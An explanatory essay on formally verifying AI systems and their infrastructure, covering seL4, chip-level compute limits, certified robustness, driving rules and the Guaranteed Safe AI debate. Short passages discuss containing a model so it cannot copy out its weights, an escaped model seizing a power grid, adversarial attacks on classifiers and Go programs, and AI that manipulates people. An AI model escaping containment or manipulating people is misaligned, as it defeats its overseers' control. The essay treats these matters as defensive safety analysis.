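Compiling correct C code can change what it computes. For example, common compilers have a setting that lets them reorder additions to save time. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes, including its floating-point arithmetic. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers on millions of random programs and found bugs in all of them, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. CompCert's main drawback is slower compiled code, because it leaves out many of the optimisations that other compilers use.

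Engineers can avoid trusting a compiler by proving properties of the machine code itself, as Anthropic did for 123 libraries, but they still have to trust the processor. In 2019 Andreas Lööw and colleagues removed this assumption too, by using CakeML, another verified compiler, to compile programs for Silver, a processor whose circuit design they had also verified. A single theorem links the program's specification to the circuit. This is the clearest example of designing hardware and software together for a proof, but Silver is a simple research processor, very different from an AI chip.

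For AI chips, this chain still has gaps. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes SF-Tensor, a start-up that is formalizing NVIDIA's PTX language in Lean to prove programs for graphics processors correct. But an unverified NVIDIA compiler still translates PTX into the machine instructions that the chip executes. Engineers can also define a network directly in Lean and have Lean check a verifier's bounds for it, but the proof doesn't cover the code that does the fast calculations on the graphics processor.

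The chip's specification is incomplete as well. NVIDIA doesn't publish exactly how its matrix units order and round their additions, so researchers have had to work it out by experiment. A chip designed for formal verification would come with a description of this behavior. For a unit that multiplies whole numbers, the description could be very short, because the output is the exact sum of the products.

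A flaw in the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in 1994, and chipmakers have since made it routine to prove arithmetic circuits correct. AI may make it easier to extend these proofs to whole accelerators. Fonseca mentions that the company Harmonic now uses its AI agent Aristotle to verify both software and hardware. In a C library for very large numbers, the agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

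### What seL4 and HACMS add

A verified foundation can be useful even if nobody has verified the network that runs on it. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that the kernel implements its specification and that a program can't read or change another program's memory without permission. The original proof took roughly 20 person-years, about nine of which went into reusable methods and tools. The developers estimated that a similar kernel would need only six person-years.

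DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested the value of such proofs in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. The teams started with a small quadcopter, which hired attackers had easily taken over. They later moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They used seL4 to divide its mission computer into compartments, and left less critical software, such as the camera's, on an ordinary unverified Linux system in one of them.

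The attackers then had six weeks and more access than a real enemy could expect. They started with control of the camera's compartment and tried to reach the rest of the helicopter, but failed. This is strong evidence that the foundation helped, because the attackers had succeeded easily before the redesign, though it doesn't prove that no attacker could succeed.

An AI model could replace the camera software. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026) reports on a project that runs a small model in a sealed compartment on seL4, using only an ordinary processor. Large models need many graphics processors, along with drivers and network software that seL4's proof doesn't cover. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the version of seL4 for multiple processor cores is also unverified, because there are still no good methods for reasoning about programs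 that run at the same time.

Some companies and researchers are now verifying other parts of this infrastructure:

- **Separating customers:** Amazon has proved key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine correct, as Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, describes. This software keeps the virtual computers of different cloud customers apart.
- **Serving models:** *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project that aims to build proved software for running language models. One danger it addresses is that a user's queries could leak to someone else whose queries run on the same graphics processor.
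- **Encrypting traffic:** Galois' *High Voltage* is an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up encrypted WireGuard connections. RAND, an American research institute, is paying for it.

RAND has also designed a data centre to protect a model's weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. The design, described in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, combines strictly separated zones, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and formally verified protocols for crossing between zones. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software, so they couldn't simply install a faster program whenever one came out.

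A foundation like this can keep attackers from stealing or altering a model, and can keep the model from accessing anything it has no permission to use. But it doesn't guarantee anything about how the model uses the permissions it has. If an agent is allowed to send payments, even a perfect kernel will let it pay a fraudster. Similarly, running a chatbot on seL4 doesn't stop it from giving dangerous medical advice.

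Even if a model turns out to be unsafe, isolation makes it harder for the model to copy its weights elsewhere, and other verified systems could limit the damage if it succeeds. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives the example of a hardened power grid, which could make it harder for an escaped model to take over.

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The projects above suggest that the answer varies by layer. Small components with exact requirements, such as kernels, encryption protocols and the software that isolates customers from each other, look feasible to verify. Drivers and programs for graphics processors look much harder because they are large, change often and depend on chips whose makers keep the details secret. Linux has around 40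 million lines of code, several thousand times as many as seL4. AI-written proofs may make size less of a problem, but they can't supply chip specifications that manufacturers haven't published.

### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers go further and want hardware to block dangerous tasks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. In their proposed world, the design software would accept only designs that are provably safe for humans, and the graphics processors would not run AI programs that lack the required proof. The laboratory's machines and the drones would have similar checks, so the attack could fail at any stage.

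The program's developer would supply a proof, and a small verified circuit on the chip would check it before the program starts, so the chip wouldn't need to find a proof itself. This makes the approach plausible for exact requirements, such as a ban on writing outside a certain part of memory. But nobody can state exactly what "provably safe for humans" means for a DNA sequence, and checking proofs in hardware doesn't change that.

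Limits on computation are much easier to specify. A 2025 proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would add a guarantee processor to each AI chip. This processor would monitor the data entering and leaving the chip, keep an accurate record of the calculations, and block any that break a rule. A sealed enclosure would protect both chips from tampering. "Flexible" means the rules could change after the chip is sold, for example when the parties to a treaty agree on a new limit. Designers could build the guarantee processor as a separate chip, or adapt the security processor or network card that AI systems already have.

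Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without a licence. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would reach this limit in less than 12 days. Each chip would have contributed only 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so no chip could detect the violation on its own. The guarantee processors would need a protocol for reliably identifying one another and adding up their counts. Engineers could specify this protocol exactly and probably verify it, because it is small and doesn't depend on what the model learns.

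Much of this technology still has to be built and tested. The design also needs safeguards against abuse, because whoever can change the rules could shut down a rival's data centres.

### Attacks outside the model

The strongest technical objection is that a proof about a circuit covers only the behaviour in the circuit's mathematical model. The model usually treats a chip as a set of perfect switches, but a real chip gives off heat and radio waves, and someone can open it.

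A proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, and memory chips don't always do so. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that memory keeps what the kernel stores there. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, although the program never writes to them. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto carried out such an attack on an NVIDIA graphics processor. Flipping one bit in an image classifier's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. In a common 16-bit format, a single flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, so a proof about the original weights no longer applies to the network. Error-correcting memory stops this attack but reduces speed and usable capacity.

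Side channels are another problem. A chip can return the right results and still leak secret data through how long it takes or how much power it uses. The proof that seL4 keeps programs' data separate doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Physical attacks can be cheap too. Some processors hold secret keys that they use to certify to outsiders what software they are running, and the guarantee processors would need something similar to identify one another. In October 2025 researchers built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract such keys from Intel processors. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but under a treaty the likely cheater owns the chips and can work on them in a laboratory for years.

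Supporters of provable hardware reply that the model could include more physics, such as the electrical interference between rows of memory. A proof could then cover attacks like Rowhammer. However, an attacker can look for a deeper physical effect that the model leaves out, or tamper with manufacturing so that the chip no longer matches its model.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues for verifying agreements without a chip that every side has to trust. It assumes that some equipment stays untrustworthy even after inspection. It also points out that a country could secretly rehearse an attack on copies of the verification equipment and wait to use it until it works reliably. Several independent layers of defence would make this harder, because the attacker would have to get through all of them at once on every attempt. A sealed, verified chip could be one of these layers,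 alongside cameras, random inspections and repeated calculations on other machines.

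## Performance compared with purely learned systems

A purely learned system gets all its behaviour from trained weights, with no separately written rules or checks on its output. Systems designed to be formally verified usually perform worse, but the gap depends heavily on the task. For recognising handwritten digits, the loss in accuracy can be less than one percentage point. For open-ended conversation, nobody has built a verified system to compare.

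### Image classification

Researchers report three figures for an image classifier. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after an attack program has searched for a harmful change to each image. This second figure is an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness. The third, certified accuracy, is a lower limit.

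Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence that offers no proof of robustness, trains a network on images altered to mislead it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. None of the 186 matched the best ordinary network on unaltered images.

The table compares the most robust of these networks with certified ones. The certified results come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), and Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks, whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. Each colour value has a range of 255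 steps, and distances are straight-line distances with that full range counted as 1.

| Images | Permitted change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct despite the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | ordinary | 99.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | adversarially trained | 93.6% | 75.3% under attack |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% proved |
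| CIFAR-10 | distance 0.5 | adversarially trained | 95.5% | 87.3% under attack |
| CIFAR-10 | distance 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% proved |
| ImageNet | none | ordinary | 91.0% | – |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per value | adversarially trained | 78.8% | 62.1% under attack |
| ImageNet | distance 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% proved |
| ImageNet | distance 1 | randomized smoothing | 79% | 64% proved with high confidence |

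SortNet is designed so that no layer can increase the largest change to any single value. When pixel values change by up to eight steps, SortNet is proven robust on 40% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 75%. Part of the gap comes from differences in the networks' size and training, so the gap doesn't show how much performance is lost by requiring proofs.

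Melis and colleagues provide a fairer comparison between two networks with the same seven-layer architecture. They train the first adversarially, then train the second on an objective with two parts. The first part rewards the second network for giving the same answers on attacked images as the first network gives on the originals. The second part uses interval arithmetic to calculate the worst score the correct label could get, and penalises the network if that score is too low. Putting more weight on the second part makes proofs easier but lowers ordinary accuracy.

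| Images | Permitted change per value | Adversarially trained: unaltered / under attack | Trained for proofs: unaltered / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% of the range | 99.5% / 99.0% | 99.3% / 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 30% of the range | 99.4% / 93.8% | 98.9% / 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 88.7% / 72.4% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 73.6% / 42.0% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
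| Small photographs in 200 categories | 1 step | 46.8% / 33.2% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

On digits, the second network has almost the same ordinary accuracy as the first. With the larger changes, it is also provably more robust, since its lower limit of 94.0% is above the first network's upper limit of 93.8%. On CIFAR-10 with changes of eight steps, the second network's ordinary accuracy is 20 percentage points lower, but its true robustness is known to within a point, because attacks succeed on nearly every image that lacks a proof.

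For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier found no proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. This shows that the verifier has serious trouble with these networks, but ten images are too few to establish the near-zero certified accuracy that the researchers' table suggests. Even if the true certified accuracy were 25%, the verifier would fail on all ten images about one time in 18.

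The lack of proofs matters because attacks improve. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine newly published defences without proofs, and defeated six completely and one partly. Today's figures come from much stronger attacks, so similar failures are less likely now, but nobody can rule them out.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing gets much better results on ImageNet by accepting a small chance of error. The classifier receives many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the answer when the majority is clear.

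Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified radius as

R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts p into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 when p is 50% and 2 when p is 97.7%. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the radius is therefore 1.

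Because a program can't test every possible noisy copy, it tests a sample of, for example, 10,000 and calculates a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, that value is about 99.93%, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.8. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. In one of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 86.6% of unaltered images correctly but had no proofs at distance 1. With σ = 1, it had proofs for 19.3% of images at that distance, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 48.0%.

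Sun and colleagues use a second network to choose the noise level for each image. They have to prove that a small change to the image alters neither this choice nor the classification, and the guarantee holds only within the smaller of the two proven radii. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 41% to 48% compared with an earlier method that also adapts the noise. They have formalized their proofs in Lean. The method needs a lot of computation, though. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 23 seconds on average on a fast consumer graphics card, whereas an ordinary classifier needs to run only once.

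Hedayatnia and colleagues remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, and then train the classifier on the cases where the denoising fails worst. Their certified accuracy of 64% on ImageNet is nearly three times that of LipNeXt, but they certified only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

An older method, DensePure, reached 67%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that DensePure takes about 36 minutes per image. The paper's own method appears to do much better than LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, with a certified accuracy of 78.2% at distance 0.5. However, its calculation needs an upper limit on how much a network can stretch distances near each image, and this limit is only estimated from samples. If the estimate is too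 low, the network may be less protected than calculated, so the result isn't a proof in the sense used here.

The ImageNet figures of 64% proved and 62.1% under attack concern different kinds of change to the image, and a network can withstand one kind without withstanding the other. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 allows every colour value to change by about two thirds of a step, while changing every value by four steps moves the image a distance of about 6. But a distance of 1 also allows a single value to change across its whole range, which the four-step limit forbids.

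### Compact proofs about small transformers

For transformers, the best evidence about how much computation a proof takes comes from a toy task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several numbers. They used mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, to test whether understanding that algorithm makes it easier to prove how accurate the network is.

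Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Testing all of them by computer shows that the networks are right about 99.9% of the time. This measures their accuracy exactly but doesn't explain how they work, and it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

The networks have one attention layer, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this to shorten the proof by showing that it only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence, and one that stands for all the others in the worst case. There are only about 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,000, such combinations. The shorter proof still guaranteed more than 90% accuracy.

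Even shorter proofs replaced parts of the network with simple patterns and assumed the worst possible effect from whatever the patterns didn't explain. They guaranteed roughly 80% accuracy at best, and often much less. The networks' actual accuracy was unchanged, but the proofs could establish less of it. Proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for networks that matched the patterns more closely.

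Wilson Wu and colleagues found a similar connection in networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. They couldn't prove any useful level of accuracy using earlier explanations of how these networks work. Using their own, more complete explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time needed to try every input.

The main obstacle to scaling this method up is the part of the model that remains unexplained. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small effects, each of which can change a score by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and change the score by about 0.1 or less. But without more information about these effects, a proof has to allow for a change of 1. Later layers in a deep network can also magnify these errors. A large language model has billions of weights that nobody can explain, so this method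 would currently give no useful guarantee.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Designers can also train a transformer to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 999 in 1,000 weights were zero. Each unit has only a few connections, which makes it easier to trace what it does.

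One model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the network that does this has only a few units and connections. Two units in an early layer detect whether a mark is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across a set of simple tasks, the parts of the network needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

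Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao compared the best of these models to GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

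In December 2025 Florent Draye and colleagues reported a way to simplify a transformer's attention that takes much less compute. They further trained existing models of up to a billion parameters to use less than 1% of their attention connections, with almost no loss in performance. The models' other weights stay dense, so the models are only partly easier to read.

None of these models has been formally verified. Gao and colleagues tested their explanations by switching off the rest of the network and measuring how well the remaining part performed on sample texts, which doesn't cover every input. In one explanation, a model tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long enough list can dilute the signal and lead to the wrong answer. The explanation is useful because it reveals this flaw, but the flaw also makes it impossible to prove that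 the model always closes brackets correctly.

Sparse weights may still help with proofs, as they did for the small digit classifiers that Xiao and colleagues pruned. Whether they would also help with language models is an open question.

### Driving

Companies are already using both rules and purely learned systems on public roads. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that limit what a learned planner may do. One of them gives the minimum distance to the car in front as

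vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative. The car drives at speed v, takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at a in the meantime and then brakes at b. The car in front drives at speed w and brakes at no more than c. The first three terms are the same as in the braking monitor described earlier, and the last is the distance the car in front needs to stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 29.4 metres. If the car in front can brake at only 5 m/s², the minimum distance falls to 14.4 metres. The more cautious assumption, that it can brake at 8 m/s², therefore roughly doubles the gap, which slows traffic and leaves room for other drivers to cut in. The proof holds for either value of c, so engineers have to choose one by judgement and measurement.

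RSS guarantees that a car following its rules never causes a collision, under the rules' own definition of blame. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions of the kinds they cover. A driver who breaks them can still hit the car, and the guarantee assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Mobileye supports that assumption statistically by building one perception system from cameras and another from radar and laser scanners, which works only to the extent that the two fail independently.

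Mobileye's chips are in well over 100 million cars, but most of them only assist a human driver. At the end of 2025, the Volkswagen vans meant to drive themselves with Mobileye's technology were still being tested with safety drivers. There was therefore no large set of driverless crash data to compare with the proof.

Waymo's self-driving system uses a mixed design. According to the company's December 2025 description, learned models interpret the sensor data and propose a path, but they also produce an explicit list of objects and a layout of the road. A separate layer then checks the proposed path. Waymo hasn't published a proof about this layer.

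Waymo's driverless cars have the best measured record. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected of human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, with similar results. This is strong evidence about injuries but not about deaths, because American drivers would cause only one or two deaths in that many miles.

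Good average performance also doesn't guarantee that a car obeys a particular rule. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. The rule against this is easy to state, and a monitor that could reliably recognise a school bus with its lights flashing could enforce it.

Tesla's system comes closest to being purely learned. Since early 2024, its cars have used a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Elon Musk said it replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argues that many driving decisions are too hard to write down. For example, a car may have to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on the traffic and how deep the puddle is.

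Tesla hasn't published any formal guarantee for this network. In late 2025 it reported that cars using the system drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. But a person supervises these cars and can take over, so the figure measures the person and the network together. In October 2025, American regulators opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes.

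Tesla also began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, in less than a million miles by outside estimates. The crashes include minor bumps, so the count can't be compared directly with Waymo's injury figures.

These records don't show whether formal rules make driving safer. Waymo's cars also have laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, and they drive only in selected areas. Any of these could explain much of their lead over Tesla. To isolate the effect of the rules, a company would have to run the same car with and without them, and none has published such a test.

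The RSS paper estimates that it would take around 30 billion miles of driving to show, by measurement alone, that a system causes no more than one death per billion hours. Engineers would have to repeat that driving after every significant software update, whereas a proof about the rules would still apply to a new planner.

### General-purpose models and mathematics

No verified system matches a general-purpose language model across its full range of tasks. However, engineers can guarantee some narrow properties of a language model's output. Chiatti and colleagues mention methods that give zero probability to any continuation that would break a specified grammar. An invoice produced this way will always have the right format, but it may contain the wrong amount. Stronger restrictions can prevent useful work. For example, agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL.

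Mathematics is the main exception. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a trained network that proposes proof steps with the proof assistant Lean, which checks them. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a separate system for geometry, it achieved a silver medallist's score.

The checker improves the system's ability as well as its reliability. Suppose a network finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checker can pick out the correct proofs, so nobody has to search for about three of them among almost 300 wrong ones. The system can then discard the failures and learn from the successes. Some of its intermediate results can also help with other problems.

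Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular step. This doesn't affect the proof's correctness, because Lean checks every step.

Language models can also do mathematics without a formal checker. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, and human experts graded their answers. But people can't grade a machine-written proof that runs to millions of lines, so proofs that long need a formal checker.

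This combination is so successful in theorem proving because the statement of a theorem is an exact specification, and checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Failed attempts are also harmless, whereas a self-driving car can't safely try 300 ways of crossing a junction to find the best one.

Exact rules aren't enough if success is hard to check. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can make only legal moves, but nobody can check whether a move preserves a winning position without a great deal of computation. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a similar program that normally plays better than any human. The opponent was a weak player in general and won by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's mistakes were all legal moves, so a program that checks only legality would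 have accepted them.

AI-written proofs have progressed so quickly in ordinary software because it has some of the same advantages as mathematics. Most requests to a chatbot lack these advantages. If someone asks for advice about a difficult conversation with their brother, there is no formal definition of a good answer and no program that could check whether an answer is good.

### Problems with these comparisons

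People who work on verification tend to pick small problems with exact requirements, such as recognizing digits, following collision rules or finding the largest of four numbers, because these suit their methods. These choices make verified systems look more competitive than they would on a random selection of useful tasks. Tumlin and colleagues describe their own tests of a verifier as demonstrations of feasibility, not exhaustive studies of how far it scales.

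But standard tests can also hide the value of a guarantee. A purely learned system with 99.5% accuracy looks excellent in a table of results, even if an attacker can make it fail on almost any image. The usual robustness tests only partly fix this. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, calls many of their assumptions narrow and artificial, since real changes come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. A network that does better on these tests may therefore be no safer on the road.

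Unequal investment might also explain some of the gap in performance. Companies spend billions on purely learned systems, and *Science of Safe AI* argues that safety is less of a priority for them because it is difficult to make money from it. Hu and colleagues trained the largest LipNeXt network on two machines with eight graphics processors each, far fewer than leading AI companies use.

Scaling tests suggest that larger networks alone won't be enough to close the accuracy gap. On a subset of ImageNet, doubling the width of the layers, which quadruples the number of parameters, raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 26.2%. Doubling it again raised it to 30.0%. If each further doubling added about 3.5 percentage points, gaining another 20 points would take roughly 4,000 times as many parameters. Better training data or a better design could change this, as has happened before.

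A percentage means different things depending on the guarantee behind it. LipNeXt's proofs cover every change within the radius, but don't account for rounding errors. Randomized smoothing allows a small chance that a certificate is wrong, and accuracy under attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. Waymo's figures describe past journeys and could change with a new city or software version. A company choosing between two systems therefore has to decide which failures it most needs to exclude before it can judge how much a lost percentage point matters.

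## The case for and against, premise by premise

The argument for designing AI systems to be verified needs four premises:

1. How hard a system is to verify depends on structure that its designers choose.
2. The properties that matter can be stated over that structure.
3. The proved part carries the risk, so little danger remains in the assumptions and the unproved parts.
4. The loss of ability is small enough for builders to accept.

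If all four premises hold for a high-stakes system, its builders should design it for verification. But a system can satisfy only some of them. The braking monitor, for example, satisfied the first two because it had a short proof and an exact rule against collisions, but it failed the third, and the car crashed when its distance sensor was wrong.

The most detailed criticism of this argument is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which mostly concerns the second and third premises. One of Dickson's targets was a proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, and Omohundro replied at length in the discussion below the article. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers Dickson and several other critics. Omohundro and Ammann are defending their own work, since both co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI paper.

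### Premise 1: designers choose how hard verification is

This premise has the best evidence. A solver took seconds to analyse a decision tree that played Pong, while a verifier failed to finish one of the same checks on a neural network within an hour. Forbidding negative weights in a network also makes it possible to prove some properties by running the network twice.

Like CSER, Omohundro answers the halting problem objection by pointing out that engineers choose which programs to write. He also thinks that a competent programmer already has an informal argument for why the code works, and that the formal version is only about four to ten times longer. A programmer without such an argument shouldn't deploy the code anywhere it could hurt people.

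He overstates Gödel's completeness theorem when he claims that it guarantees a proof for every safe system. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every mathematical structure satisfying the chosen axioms, and it sets no limit on a proof's length. A safe system with finitely many inputs does have a proof, since someone could in principle check every input, but there are usually far too many to check in practice. Verification therefore needs a short proof, and whether one exists depends on how the system is structured.

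A more serious objection is that good structure helps verify parts of a system but not the whole. Chip designers have the most experience with this. In 2023, engineers reported that they had split the problem of verifying a 64-bit floating-point division circuit into pieces that suited their proof tool, and then proved the circuit correct in seven and a half hours. Yet chipmakers still test complete processors by simulating them on random inputs, because whole designs are too big to prove correct.

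Omohundro replies that the engineers who designed the processor must have had reasons to think it would work, and that AI will soon be able to turn such reasons into proofs. Engineers also need to prove each result only once and can then reuse the proof in larger ones. This reply is plausible for anything people designed, but it doesn't help with a large trained network, because nobody ever had an argument for why its weights are right. For a learned component, the first premise holds only if designers restrict the network itself, which may make it less capable.

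### Premise 2: the important properties can be stated

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that a machine for making DNA could come with a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson answers that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

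Misinformation looks even harder to him. A chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or where they will repost it, so it isn't clear whose mind to model. A genuine photograph shown out of context can also mislead people, which makes "misinformation" itself difficult to define.

Omohundro replies that he meant for a biosafety board, not a computer, to judge which DNA is harmless. The board would cryptographically sign the sequences it approves, and the machine would make only those with a valid signature. That requirement is exact, and engineers could prove that the machine's software meets it. But people could still misjudge which sequences are dangerous, and researchers would have to wait for approval. This is a good answer to a narrower question than the one Dickson asked.

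Ammann proposes a more ambitious test, in which a program would check every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane each time. If none of the pairs can let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

However, DNA can also do harm without causing infection, for example by making a bacterium resistant to antibiotics. The scheme would also require reliable bounds on how proteins interact, and Ammann agrees that it is too hard for current technology.

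Requirements about a program's own behaviour are much easier to state than requirements about its effects on everything else. Suppose an AI agent must never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Its developers can't specify this requirement without a list of the bugs, and a ban on contacting any server would make the agent useless. Omohundro would instead have the database's owners prove that no sequence of requests can corrupt it. This replaces one impossible specification with many ordinary ones, but it means rebuilding much of the world's software.

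The two sides agree more on this premise than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

But Ammann also presents it as a way to use AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification against exploiting human psychology. The commenter also asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if such an AI did only tasks with formally checkable answers. That share matters because the value of the second premise depends on how many important tasks it covers.

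### Premise 3: the proved part carries the risk

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. Dickson points out that this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If each failure has one cause, flawless software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

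A proof that removes 20% of the risk leaves 80%, which makes a system 1.25 times as safe, while one that removes 95% leaves 5%, which makes it 20 times as safe. The premise is therefore much more plausible for some systems than for others. In a computer attack, for example, most of the danger comes through software, and verified components withstood sustained attacks on DARPA's helicopter.

An attacker can also change these shares. Once engineers have proved the software correct, a spy who can't find a bug may bribe an employee or tamper with a chip instead, whereas faulty valves don't become more common. Omohundro agrees that every unproved part is a potential weakness, and concludes that engineers should extend the proofs to hardware, supply chains and maintenance.

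He compares the task to building bridges. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely collapse, although nobody has derived their safety from particle physics. Engineers instead follow design rules tested against experience. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or its owner.

But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow all of them and still build in a fatal weakness. An AI told to minimise cost might do the same without ill intent, by using less material wherever the rules don't forbid it. Omohundro accepts that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary and wants models that explicitly include one. Nobody has written such models for bridges, let alone for most other things.

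Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs data on the state of the world at the start, which can be hard to collect. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that a proof often needs only a bound on the starting state. A model that correctly puts an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be useful without predicting the exact temperature.

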